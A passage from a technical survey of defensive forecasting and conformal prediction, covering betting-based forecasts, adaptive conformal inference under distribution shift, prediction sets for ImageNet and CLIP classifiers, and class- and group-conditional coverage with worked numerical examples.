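Skeptic's capital therefore changes by S(p) × (y − p). If the forecast is 0.3 and Skeptic buys two tickets, he gains 1.4 if it rains and loses 0.6 if it does not. He can also sell tickets, which makes S(p) negative.

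Skeptic's capital measures the evidence against the forecasts. If the forecasts are the true probabilities and Skeptic never risks going into debt, the probability that he ever multiplies his capital by 100 is at most 1 in 100. Conversely, the French mathematician Jean Ville showed in the 1930s that if the forecasts imply that an event has a probability below 1 in 100, Skeptic has a strategy that multiplies his capital more than a hundredfold whenever that event happens. Any statistical test of the forecasts can thus be turned into a betting strategy.

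The main theorem is that Forecaster can stop Skeptic's capital from ever growing, whatever Reality does. It requires S to be continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast changes the bet only slightly. The proof gives Forecaster's strategy:

- If S(p) is zero for some p, announce that p. Skeptic then holds no tickets.
- If S(p) is positive for every p, announce 1. Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that can never pay more than 1.
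- If S(p) is negative for every p, announce 0. Skeptic gives his tickets away and may have to pay out on them.

A continuous function that is never zero cannot change sign, so there are no other cases.

Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, credits Leonid Levin with stating the result in 1976, in the language of Kolmogorov's theory. *Predictions as statements and decisions* attributes the first version for the betting game to Takemura, in 2004.

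### From a bet to a forecasting rule

The theorem converts a test into a forecasting rule that is certain to pass it. How good the forecasts are depends on the test.

The simplest test compares the average forecast with the share of rounds in which the event happened. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, derive the rule for this test with a little algebra. Let E be the sum of the errors y − p so far. After a new round with forecast p and outcome y, the square of the sum is

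(E + y − p)² = E² + 2E(y − p) + (y − p)².

Forecaster does not know y but can keep the middle term, 2E(y − p), from being positive. If E is positive, the forecasts have been too low on average, and a forecast of 1 makes y − p zero or negative. If E is negative, a forecast of 0 makes y − p zero or positive. E² therefore grows by at most 1 per round. After T rounds, E is at most √T in absolute value, so the average error is at most 1/√T.

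The actual error is smaller still. Suppose Forecaster starts with 0 and also announces 0 whenever E is zero. After the first round, each forecast then repeats the previous outcome. For the outcomes 1, 1, 0, 1, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the errors are 1, 0, −1, 1, which sum to 1, the last outcome. The sum always equals the last outcome, because every earlier outcome is added once and then subtracted as the next forecast. The average error is therefore at most 1/T. No method can guarantee an error below 1/(2T).

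These forecasts are nevertheless useless. If the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, the rule is wrong in every round after the first, even though its average error is at most 1/T. Vovk and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2005, remarking that Forecaster "fulfils his task too well".

They therefore moved on to a stricter test, calibration. Forecasts are *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a forecast near 30 percent, and the same holds for every other value. To test this by betting, Skeptic divides his money among many pairs of accounts, each responsible for forecasts near one value. Let I(p) be a bell-shaped function that is large when p is near the pair's value. One account stakes a small fraction ε × I(p) of its money on the event, and its twin stakes the same fraction against it. If past forecasts near that value were too low, the first account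 has grown and the twin has shrunk, so the pair as a whole now bets on the event. For small ε, the pair's net bet is proportional to

I(p) × the sum over past rounds i of I(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ).

Adding up all the pairs gives Skeptic's total bet, up to a constant factor:

S(p) = sum over past rounds i of K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ), where K(p, pᵢ) = exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²).

This is a weighted sum of past errors. An error gets full weight if its forecast was equal to p and almost none if its forecast was far from p, and σ sets how fast the weight falls. By the theorem, Forecaster should announce a p at which the sum is zero. If no such p exists, the forecast is 1 when the sum is positive for every p and 0 when it is negative for every p. Vovk and colleagues call this the *K29 algorithm*, after Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers.

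Here are three rounds with σ = 0.1. In the first round there are no past errors, so any forecast will do, and Forecaster announces 0.5. The event happens, so the error is +0.5. The weighted sum is now positive for every p, so the second forecast is 1. The event does not happen, so the error is −1. The weighted sum is now 0.5 × K(p, 0.5) − K(p, 1), which is positive near 0.5 and negative near 1. It is zero at about 0.72, which is the third forecast.

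Vovk and colleagues ran K29 with σ = 0.01 on 1,000 random bits, in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. Its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which is essentially the share of 1s so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. Laplace's rule reacts slowly, since after 1,000 zeros the share of 1s has fallen only to about a quarter. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly. They rose again when the ones began, but slowed around 0.5, where its earlier forecasts had been.

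Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative, because a forecaster who ignores the weather map can be perfectly calibrated. In the full version of K29, the weights also depend on background information, so past errors count for more if they were made on days with a map similar to today's. Perdomo and Recht show that the average weighted error then shrinks toward zero at a rate of 1/√T. Afterwards, an analyst can treat the outcomes as if they had been drawn with the forecast probabilities, for any purpose that the weights take into account. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends the approach to models that generate outcomes.

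In 1985 the statistician Philip Dawid objected that Reality can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, so that any deterministic forecasting method is miscalibrated. Against this Reality, a defensive forecaster's forecasts approach 0.5 from both sides. They are still miscalibrated, but only a test that separates forecasts as close as 0.4999 and 0.5001 can detect it, and a continuous bet cannot do this. To pass discontinuous tests as well, Forecaster has to randomise. Vovk shows in his 2007 note that, for an event that either happens or does not, it is enough to choose at random between two forecasts, which can be as close together as Forecaster likes.

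### Adaptive conformal inference

The on-line conformal method of 2002 also receives the true outcome after each prediction, but its error rate converges to α only if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which stock prices and election returns are not. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, used conformal scores without this assumption. Like a defensive forecaster, their method corrects for its past errors.

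The method uses a working miscoverage level αₜ in place of the fixed α. In each round the user computes the threshold from recent scores, as in split conformal prediction but at level αₜ, and returns the prediction set. The user then learns the true answer and updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errorₜ),

where the error is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 if it contained it. The *step size* γ sets how fast the method reacts.

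With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values in their experiments, the level starts at α₁ = 0.1. If the first set misses the answer, the new level is 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955. If the set contains the answer, the new level is 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.1005. One miss therefore lowers the level as much as nine successes raise it. With 1,250 recent scores, a first miss moves the threshold from the 1,125th smallest score to the 1,131st, which makes the next set slightly larger.

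Whatever the data, the share of misses in the first T rounds differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof relies on the level αₜ staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it cannot miss and the level rises. If αₜ rises above 1, the method returns the empty set, so it must miss and the level falls. The level also equals its starting value plus γ times the sum of all past differences α − error. That sum is therefore bounded, and dividing it by T gives the result.

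For the values above, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 rounds, it allows a miss rate of up to 28 percent. Guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 rounds, or about 72 years of trading days. Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound can hardly be improved without assumptions about the starting level, because the method may start far from the right level.

The simplest defensive forecaster also keeps track of the sum of past errors. Its forecast jumps to 0 or 1 as soon as the sum changes sign, while the adaptive method moves its level a little each time. The adaptive rule is a form of on-line gradient descent, a standard way of learning from one example at a time. Perdomo and Recht do not know how to derive on-line gradient descent from defensive forecasting, although they think the two are close in spirit. They point out that some defensive forecasts can be found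 with David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about repeated games. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) applies Blackwell's theory to the adaptive method.

### Stock prices and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested the method in two settings. The first was the daily volatility of individual stocks, measured as the squared relative change in the opening price. They predicted it with GARCH, a standard model in economics, refitted daily to the last 1,250 trading days. The score was the prediction error divided by the prediction. They compared the adaptive method with a version that kept the level fixed at 0.1, and measured *local coverage*, the share of days in a moving 500-day window when the interval contained the true value.

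With the fixed level, local coverage drifted far from 90 percent, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae it collapsed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept local coverage within the range expected from independent random errors. The paper's main plots show four of the twelve stocks, picked because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve. Even the adaptive method's coverage varied much more widely when Gibbs and Candès used the plain error as the score, without dividing it by the prediction.

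In their second experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted the number of votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties in 2020 from data such as age, income and education. *The Washington Post* had used a conformal method for this on election night. The counties that report first are not typical of the rest, since small rural counties tend to finish before large cities, and the east coast before the west. To imitate the second effect, they ordered the counties by time zone, and at random within each zone. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90 percent. Because the reporting order was simulated, the experiment does not show how either method would have performed on election night.

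### What later methods improve

The most obvious weakness of the adaptive rule is its step size, γ. If γ is too small, the method recovers slowly after a large change, and if it is too large, the sets grow and shrink needlessly. Users cannot tune it on past data if the future may be different. In their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès ran several copies of the rule with different step sizes and gave more weight to those that had recently done well.

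In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) remove the step size by returning to betting. They imagine a market with two stocks. For α = 0.1, a pound in the first stock becomes £10 after a miss and nothing after a success. A pound in the second becomes £1.11 after a success and nothing after a miss. If exactly one set in ten misses, neither stock makes money on average. An investor can profit only if the miss rate differs from one in ten, just as Skeptic can profit only from bad forecasts.

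An algorithm that Thomas Cover developed for real portfolios divides the money by weighting every possible fixed split by how much it would have earned so far. After a run of misses, it moves money into the first stock, which widens the next interval. The guarantees also hold when prediction errors grow over time, whereas some earlier methods needed to know the maximum error in advance. In experiments on real and simulated data, Liu and colleagues got a better trade-off between interval size and coverage than with earlier on-line methods.

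A second line of work examines the drawbacks of the long-run guarantee when the data turn out to be independent draws from one distribution. A perfect method then misses with probability exactly 10 percent in every round. Over 10,000 rounds it makes about 1,000 errors, give or take 30, and this typical deviation grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The adaptive rule's deviation never exceeds 181, however long it runs. After about 360,000 rounds, that limit is smaller than the perfect method's typical deviation. To stay within it, a method must sometimes return sets that are larger or smaller than they should be.

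Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* when this starts to matter. They consider methods whose miss rate must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every data sequence. Setting β = 1 gives the same rate as the adaptive rule with a constant step. For β up to 1/2, a method can satisfy the guarantee and still come as close to exact coverage on well-behaved data as split conformal prediction does, up to a constant factor. Their method runs split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the number of errors is about to leave the permitted range. For β above 1/2, every method must stray further from exact coverage on well-behaved data, even if the distribution is known. The adaptive rule strays further than necessary for any β between 0 and 1, even if its steps shrink over time.

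Other papers study how the coverage requirement affects the size of the sets. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) compares a method's intervals with the shortest single interval that would have given the required coverage in hindsight. For exchangeable sequences a method can have both good coverage and short intervals, but for arbitrary sequences short intervals lead to extra errors. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines users who have a strict limit on misses at every point in time and must enlarge their sets whenever they have nearly reached it.

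Gibbs and Candès also assumed that the user learns the true answer after every round. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the method must either give a prediction set or query the true answer in each round, and it sees the true answer only when it queries. The aim is to control both coverage and the number of queries. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) also assumes limited feedback, and lets an opponent choose the data in response to the method's past predictions.

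### A rule that never looks at the data

Perdomo and Recht object that the long-run guarantee is too easy to meet. They apply the defensive strategy to prediction sets that contain all values up to a forecast p, with target coverage q. If coverage so far is at or below q, the forecast is the highest possible value, so the set contains everything. If coverage is above q, the forecast is the lowest possible value, so the set contains nothing.

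With q = 0.9, the first set contains everything. Coverage is then 100 percent, so the second set is empty. Coverage drops to 50 percent, and the next nine sets contain everything. The empty sets come in rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on. The rule never uses the outcomes, because it knows in advance which sets will succeed. Its coverage after T rounds differs from q by at most

max(q, 1 − q) / (T − 1).

For 1,000 rounds and q = 0.9, this is 0.09 percentage points, about 1/200 of the adaptive rule's bound of 18 points, so the useless rule does better by this measure.

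The blind rule resembles the procedure that returns everything 90 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, except that it needs no random numbers. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the size of the sets reveals that such a procedure is uninformative. Local coverage does not reveal this, because the blind rule misses exactly once in any ten consecutive rounds after the first, and so would have had perfect local coverage in both of Gibbs and Candès's experiments. Their bound would also hold for worthless scores, since it uses only the fact that the set contains everything when the level is below 0 and nothing when it is above 1. The case for the adaptive method therefore depends on its intervals being reasonably narrow, which neither the bound nor the coverage plots can establish. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) faces the same difficulty in its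 theory, and excludes uninformative procedures by allowing only sets made of a limited number of intervals.

To rule out the blind rule, Perdomo and Recht propose requiring the right coverage on chosen subsets of the rounds as well as overall. The subsets should depend on the forecast as well as the inputs. If they depended only on the inputs, such as weekdays and weekends, a separate copy of the blind rule for each subset would still pass. When the rounds are also divided by forecast, the blind rule fails because its coverage is 100 percent on the rounds in which it forecasts the highest value and zero on the others.

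The method is K29 with coverage errors in place of forecast errors. For each candidate p, it adds up the past differences between coverage (1 or 0) and q, giving more weight to rounds that belong to the same subsets as the current input and p. If the sum is at least zero at the lowest possible p, the method forecasts that value. If the sum is at most zero at the highest possible p, it forecasts the highest. Otherwise, the sum changes from negative to positive in between.

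Here the method cannot always find a zero, because the sum jumps when p crosses the border of a subset. It instead finds two values of p very close together, one with a negative sum and one with a positive sum, and chooses between them at random. If the sums are −2 and 3, it picks the first value with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5, so the average sum is zero.

Randomising helps only if the outcome rarely falls between the two values. Perdomo and Recht therefore assume that the outcome in each round comes from a distribution in which the probability of any interval is at most L times its length, for some constant L that the user need not know. An opponent may choose a different distribution every round, knowing the two values and their probabilities but not which value the method will pick. This assumption is stronger than that of Gibbs and Candès, who allow any data.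 The guarantee also holds in expectation, whereas theirs holds for every sequence.

The guarantee is also weaker because it allows larger errors. Suppose ten non-overlapping subsets have 1,000 rounds each. If L is small compared with the number of rounds, the bound on the expected surplus or shortage of successes is about √10,000 = 100 in each subset, or ten percentage points of coverage. The blind rule's overall count is never off by as much as one success. A user who wants accurate coverage on small subsets needs many rounds.

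The repair is closely related to low *swap regret*, a notion from the theory of on-line learning. An algorithm has low *regret* if it does almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, and low swap regret if this also holds separately for the rounds in which it made each particular choice. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that low regret within each group of inputs need not give any useful coverage, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. It also shows that low swap regret within each group is equivalent to having the right coverage for every group and every threshold. These groups are collections of rounds in a stream, and the user has to name them before the stream begins. Coverage for groups within a fixed dataset is a separate problem with its own methods.

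## ImageNet: prediction sets from deep image classifiers

Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman applied conformal prediction to neural networks in 2007, using the split method that Papadopoulos and colleagues had introduced in 2002. Statisticians took up conformal prediction before most machine-learning researchers did. Tibshirani credits Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman of Carnegie Mellon University with starting statisticians' interest, through papers in 2013 and 2014 on regression and on estimating probability densities. In 2018 Lei and Wasserman, with Tibshirani and other Carnegie Mellon colleagues, extended the theory to regression with very many variables. Tibshirani then worked on related problems with Rina Foygel Barber, Aaditya Ramdas and Emmanuel Candès. In June 2020 Candès and two Stanford colleagues published a new score for classifiers, and in September a group at Berkeley adapted it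 to large image networks.

By then the split version was the only practical choice. With 1,000 labels and 20,000 photographs, full conformal prediction would take 20 million training runs. Nguyen, Barber and colleagues, in *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, call the full version infeasible for deep networks. The split version needs only the outputs of one finished network on the calibration examples, so it also works with a network that someone else trained. The jackknife+, a method by Barber and colleagues, gives smaller sets because it trains the model once for each example, leaving that example out, instead of holding back a separate calibration set. However, its guarantee drops from 90 to 80 percent, and a large network would need far too many training runs.

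### Three scores for one photograph

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In its standard version, each photograph belongs to one of 1,000 classes, such as fox squirrel, water jug or flamingo. Suppose a network gives four labels, A to D, softmax outputs of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and gives the rest practically nothing. Researchers commonly use three scores.

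- The *simple score* is one minus the label's probability.
- The *adaptive score* is the sum of the probabilities from the most probable label down to the candidate, including the candidate's own. It comes from Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, and the resulting sets are known as adaptive prediction sets, or APS.
- The *penalised score* is the adaptive score plus a fixed charge for every place in the ranking after a chosen one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, introduced it under the name RAPS, where the R stands for "regularized".

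With a charge of 0.1 for every place after the first, the scores are:

| Label | Probability | Simple | Adaptive | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Calibration gives each score its own threshold. If the thresholds were 0.80 for the simple score, 0.96 for the adaptive score and 1.00 for the penalised score, the prediction set would contain A and B under the simple and penalised scores, and A, B and C under the adaptive score.

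*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016), by Mauricio Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, shows that when the network's probabilities are correct, the simple score gives the smallest average set of any method with the same coverage. Each label added to a set increases the total size by one and the total coverage by the label's probability. Reaching 90 percent coverage with the fewest labels therefore means taking the most probable labels across all photographs, by applying the same probability cut-off to every photograph.

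The same cut-off works badly on hard photographs. Suppose the network gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.10. Each label then has a simple score of 0.90, which is above the threshold, so the set is empty and cannot contain the true label. The adaptive score returns nine of the ten labels, and the penalised score returns five. Romano and colleagues tested this with simulated data, for which they knew the true probabilities. When both methods used those probabilities, the adaptive score had the right coverage even on the hardest group of inputs, while a single cut-off on the probability fell well short of it. The adaptive sets were slightly larger.

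If the top label has probability 0.97, its adaptive score is also 0.97, so at a threshold of 0.96 the prediction set would be empty even though the network is almost sure of the answer. Romano and colleagues therefore multiply the candidate label's own probability by a random number between 0 and 1 before adding it to the score. The label in this example then exceeds the threshold only about one time in a hundred.

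### The first large ImageNet experiment

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the adaptive and penalised scores on nine networks that others had already trained. In each of 100 trials they drew 20,000 ImageNet photographs for calibration and 20,000 more for testing, with a target coverage of 90 percent. They also tried treating the softmax outputs as true probabilities, adding labels until the total reached 0.9. This gave coverage of 88.5 to 89.6 percent, while both conformal scores gave almost exactly 90 percent on every network. The table shows the average number of labels per set for four of the nine networks.

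| Network | Top label correct | Softmax at face value | Adaptive | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 17.1 | 19.7 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 9.78 | 10.4 | 2.11 |
| ShuffleNet | 69.4% | 28.9 | 31.9 | 5.05 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 75.4 | 89.1 | 5.32 |

These networks are now old, but the gap between the last two columns is still instructive. For ResNet-152, a rule that returned the top two or three labels for every photograph needed only 2.63 labels on average, while the adaptive sets were four times as large. Inception and ShuffleNet were equally accurate, but Inception's adaptive sets were almost three times the size of ShuffleNet's, so accuracy does not explain the difference.

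The cause is the long tail of tiny probabilities. Suppose the top five labels have a total probability of 0.90 and the other 995 share the remaining 0.10, about 0.0001 each. At a threshold of 0.95, the adaptive set has to include about 500 of them. Their order is mostly chance, because the network's probabilities for such unlikely labels are unreliable. For some calibration photographs the true label is in this tail, which raises the threshold. The true label is outside ResNet-152's top five for 6 percent of photographs, so a 95 percent set must sometimes include labels from the tail. If a penalty of 0.01 were added to the total for each label after the fifth and the threshold stayed the same, the set in the example would include only four labels from the tail.

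The penalty also affects how well the sets adapt to the difficulty of each photograph. A method with 90 percent coverage for every photograph would also have 90 percent coverage among sets of any size, so Angelopoulos and colleagues checked coverage by set size. Without a penalty, ResNet-152's sets of more than 100 labels contained the true label 97 percent of the time, and its sets of at most one label did so 88 percent of the time. With a penalty of 0.1 for each label ranked after the fifth, sets of seven to ten labels had only 71 percent coverage, because the penalty cut them short on hard photographs. A light penalty, between 0.001 and 0.01, gave the most even coverage.

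The paper reports that the penalised score produces smaller sets and adapts better, but these results come from different penalties, so a user has to choose between the two aims. A penalty of 0.2 reduced ResNet-152's sets to about 2.1 labels on average. When the researchers chose the penalty to even out coverage, they considered only values up to 0.002, and at 0.001 the average set still had about seven labels.

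### Temperature scaling

Dabah and Tirer (2024) compared all three scores in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* and found that temperature scaling, a routine step before calibration, had a large effect on the results.

*Temperature scaling* corrects overconfidence in a network's probabilities. It divides the network's raw outputs by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax step. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.56, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.06. The user chooses the T that makes the top probability match the network's accuracy as closely as possible. For the ResNet-152 in this study, T was 1.227.

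More honest probabilities might be expected to give better sets, but the adaptive sets grew. These are the results for ResNet-152 at 90 percent coverage:

| Score | Labels per set, before scaling | Labels per set, after scaling | Coverage error in worst 5% of classes, before | Coverage error in worst 5% of classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.95 | 1.92 | 23.1 points | 23.9 points |
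| Adaptive | 6.34 | 11.1 | 16.0 points | 13.8 points |
| Penalised | 2.71 | 4.30 | 17.6 points | 15.2 points |

Angelopoulos and colleagues had applied temperature scaling first, so this step probably accounts for part of their average of ten labels.

Dabah and Tirer attribute the growth to the scores of typical photographs falling by more than the threshold. They prove that raising T above 1 lowers the adaptive score of every label except the last in the ranking, unless the probabilities are already equal, and therefore also lowers the threshold. But the threshold depends on hard calibration photographs, whose probabilities are already fairly even and change little. A typical photograph has one dominant label, and its probabilities change a lot. For example, if scaling lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80, the set for the four probabilities above grows from one label to two. Before scaling,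 the first label scores 0.81 and the second 0.90, so only the first is included. After scaling, the second label scores 0.75, so both are included. Dabah and Tirer prove that the threshold falls, but their argument that the sets grow is only approximate, because it assumes that the same calibration photograph determines the threshold before and after scaling.

A higher T gives larger sets and more even coverage across classes, so they suggest that the user choose one temperature for the prediction sets, based on this trade-off, and keep a separate one for reporting probabilities. Temperature hardly affects the simple score, which gave the smallest sets throughout and the worst coverage for neglected classes.

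### A thousand classes and a few images of each

It can matter a lot when errors are spread unevenly over classes. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that reads head scans and returns sets with 90 percent coverage. If the sets contain only common and fairly harmless diagnoses, a doctor who relies on them will miss every brain haemorrhage. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the split method had overall coverage of 89.8 percent, but coverage was 99.2 percent for flamingos and 50.8 percent for water jugs.

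One solution is to calibrate each class separately, using only the photographs of that class. This guarantees 90 percent coverage for every class, but it needs many calibration photographs. A class with fewer than nine has no finite threshold, so its label goes into every set. If all 1,000 classes had ten photographs each, each threshold would be the largest of the ten scores, and about 107 classes would have long-run coverage below 80 percent. The guarantee would still hold, because it is an average over random draws of the calibration photographs.

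Ding and colleagues propose pooling classes that behave alike. Their method, *clustered conformal prediction*, has four steps.

1. Set aside part of the calibration data for grouping the classes.
2. Describe each class by a few points of its score distribution, such as the median and the score that 90 percent of its photographs stay below.
3. Group classes with similar descriptions, using a standard clustering algorithm.
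4. Compute one threshold per group from the rest of the calibration data. Classes too rare to group get the common threshold.

The guarantee now holds for each group of classes. It also holds approximately for each single class, and more closely when the classes in a group have more similar scores. If the share of photographs scoring below any given value differs by at most 3 percentage points between classes in a group, each class has at least 87 percent coverage.

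The table gives ImageNet results for the simple score with a 90 percent target. In each cell, the first number is the average set size and the second is the average distance of a class's coverage from 90 percent.

| Calibration images per class, on average | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 labels, 5.2 points | 354.4 labels, 7.7 points | 2.5 labels, 4.9 points |
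| 20 | 1.9 labels, 5.2 points | 23.0 labels, 5.4 points | 2.7 labels, 3.9 points |
| 50 | 1.9 labels, 5.3 points | 5.1 labels, 3.4 points | 2.6 labels, 3.1 points |
| 75 | 1.9 labels, 5.2 points | 4.2 labels, 2.8 points | 2.7 labels, 2.8 points |

The figure of 354 labels arises because, when photographs are drawn at random with an average of ten per class, about a third of the classes get eight or fewer, and those labels go into every set. Clustering avoids this, but with ten photographs per class it improves only slightly on a single threshold for all classes, and the choice of score matters more. With a single threshold, the penalised score had an average gap of 3.0 points and sets of 5.2 labels, while the adaptive score had a gap of 2.6 points but sets of 26 labels.

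### Rare species

Clustering cannot help classes with almost no calibration images, which are common outside benchmarks. The plant-identification app Pl@ntNet receives thousands of pictures of common plants but only a handful of rare ones. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) studied a dataset from the app with 1,081 species. At 90 percent coverage, the simple score with one threshold gave sets of 1.57 species on average, but 421 species had coverage of 50 percent or less. Using a separate threshold for each species left none with coverage that low, but the average set had 780 species, too many to help someone identify a plant.

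The remedy is to divide each softmax output by the species' share of the training images. Suppose a common plant has a softmax output of 0.60 and makes up 3 percent of the images, and a rare one has an output of 0.03 and makes up 0.1 percent. The ratios are 20 and 30, so the rare plant enters the set first. If the probabilities are accurate, this rule gives the smallest sets for a given average coverage across species, with each species counted equally. On the Pl@ntNet data it gave sets averaging 2.57 species and reduced the number of badly covered species from 421 to 180. The 90 percent guarantee still applies only to all pictures together. For conservation work, the user can also give extra weight to endangered species, which raised their coverage but made the sets slightly larger.

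A second remedy sets each species' threshold between its separate threshold and the common one. Moving 1 percent of the way towards the common threshold cut the average set from 780 species to 7.6. Under the simple score, a species with too few calibration images has a threshold of 1, so every prediction set includes it. If the common threshold is 0.8, the move lowers the species' threshold to 0.998, and the species then needs a probability of at least 0.002 to be included. This excludes most of the wrong candidates. The guarantee weakens from 90 to 80 percent, although coverage in the experiments stayed close to 90 percent.

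### Models that classify from descriptions

Many image classifiers no longer need training on the classes they recognise. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pairs of images and texts to place matching pairs close together in a shared space. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short description of each class, and the model converts the similarity between the photograph and each description into softmax outputs. The split method works on these outputs as on any others, as long as the calibration images come from the same task.

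Users often adapt such models to their task with a few labelled images. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, point out that using the calibration images for this breaks exchangeability, because the model is then fitted to the labels of the calibration images but not to those of the new ones. Their method instead adjusts the outputs for calibration and new images together, so that the total assigned to each class matches its share of the calibration set, without using the label of any individual image. In tests of CLIP on 15 datasets, this made the prediction sets up to 20 percent smaller.

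Coverage for single classes remains the weak point, and it is hard to measure. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, warn that the average coverage gap is reliable only when each group has many test examples. With 50 test images per class, even a method with exactly 90 percent coverage for every class would show an average gap of about 3.3 points by chance.

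Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. Sketches are not exchangeable with photographs, so the guarantee does not apply, but overall coverage with the adaptive score was still about 86 percent. However, 10 to 12 percent of classes had coverage below 70 percent, and in the worst classes the sets never contained the right answer. Sharma and Dutta also simulated a perfect method with 50 sketches per class, and almost no class had coverage below 70 percent.

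The simple score did worse than the adaptive one on the sketches, with coverage of 77 to 84 percent. On a collection of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, its coverage fell to between 29 and 45 percent, against 65 to 82 percent for the adaptive score. The simple score's small sets on familiar images are therefore a poor reason to prefer it if the images may change. SigLIP rates each class independently, so its outputs do not add up to 1, and the adaptive sets contain nearly every label unless the user first applies softmax to its raw outputs.

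The classes with low coverage were mostly those the models often misclassified. When the top label was correct, the set contained the true label 97 to 99 percent of the time, and otherwise only 65 to 75 percent of the time. Results on photographs barely predicted which classes would have low coverage on sketches, so computing a separate threshold for each class from photographs did not help. Raising the target to 99.9 percent increased coverage of CLIP's worst class to only 31 percent, with sets of 453 labels. The adjustment by Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues restored overall coverage to 89 or 90 percent but left the worst class at zero. Only calibration on labelled sketches of every class made a large difference, and coverage of the worst class still reached only 75 percent.

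## Crime rates in American communities: coverage on average and coverage for each group

If a method has 95 percent coverage for nine tenths of a population and 45 percent for the remaining tenth, its average coverage is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 percent. The method meets a 90 percent conformal guarantee even though its prediction sets miss the true value more than half the time for the smaller group.

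Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) lists eight ways to make the marginal guarantee conditional, depending on what we hold fixed. Holding the calibration set fixed is the easiest, since split conformal prediction already gives coverage near the target for most large calibration sets. Holding the label fixed means, for example, 90 percent coverage for flamingos and 90 percent for water jugs. Holding the input fixed is the strictest, because it requires 90 percent coverage for each particular patient or town. Group-conditional coverage, for instance for all towns with high unemployment, is stricter than the marginal guarantee but less strict than holding the input fixed.

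### Split conformal prediction on the crime data

Researchers often study the problem on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities. The task is to predict a community's violent crime rate per head from its social and economic features. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) used nine features: population size, unemployment, median income, the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents, and the shares of two age groups. They fitted a linear regression to 650 communities, calibrated on another 650 and tested on the remaining 694, with a target coverage of 90 percent. The score was the absolute difference between the predicted and actual crime rates. They repeated this with 200 random splits.

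They measured coverage for each racial group as a weighted average over the test communities. For the Black population, each community's weight is proportional to its percentage of Black residents. Suppose three towns are 60, 30 and 10 percent Black, and the interval misses the true crime rate only in the first. Unweighted coverage is then 67 percent, but weighted coverage for the Black population is 40 percent.

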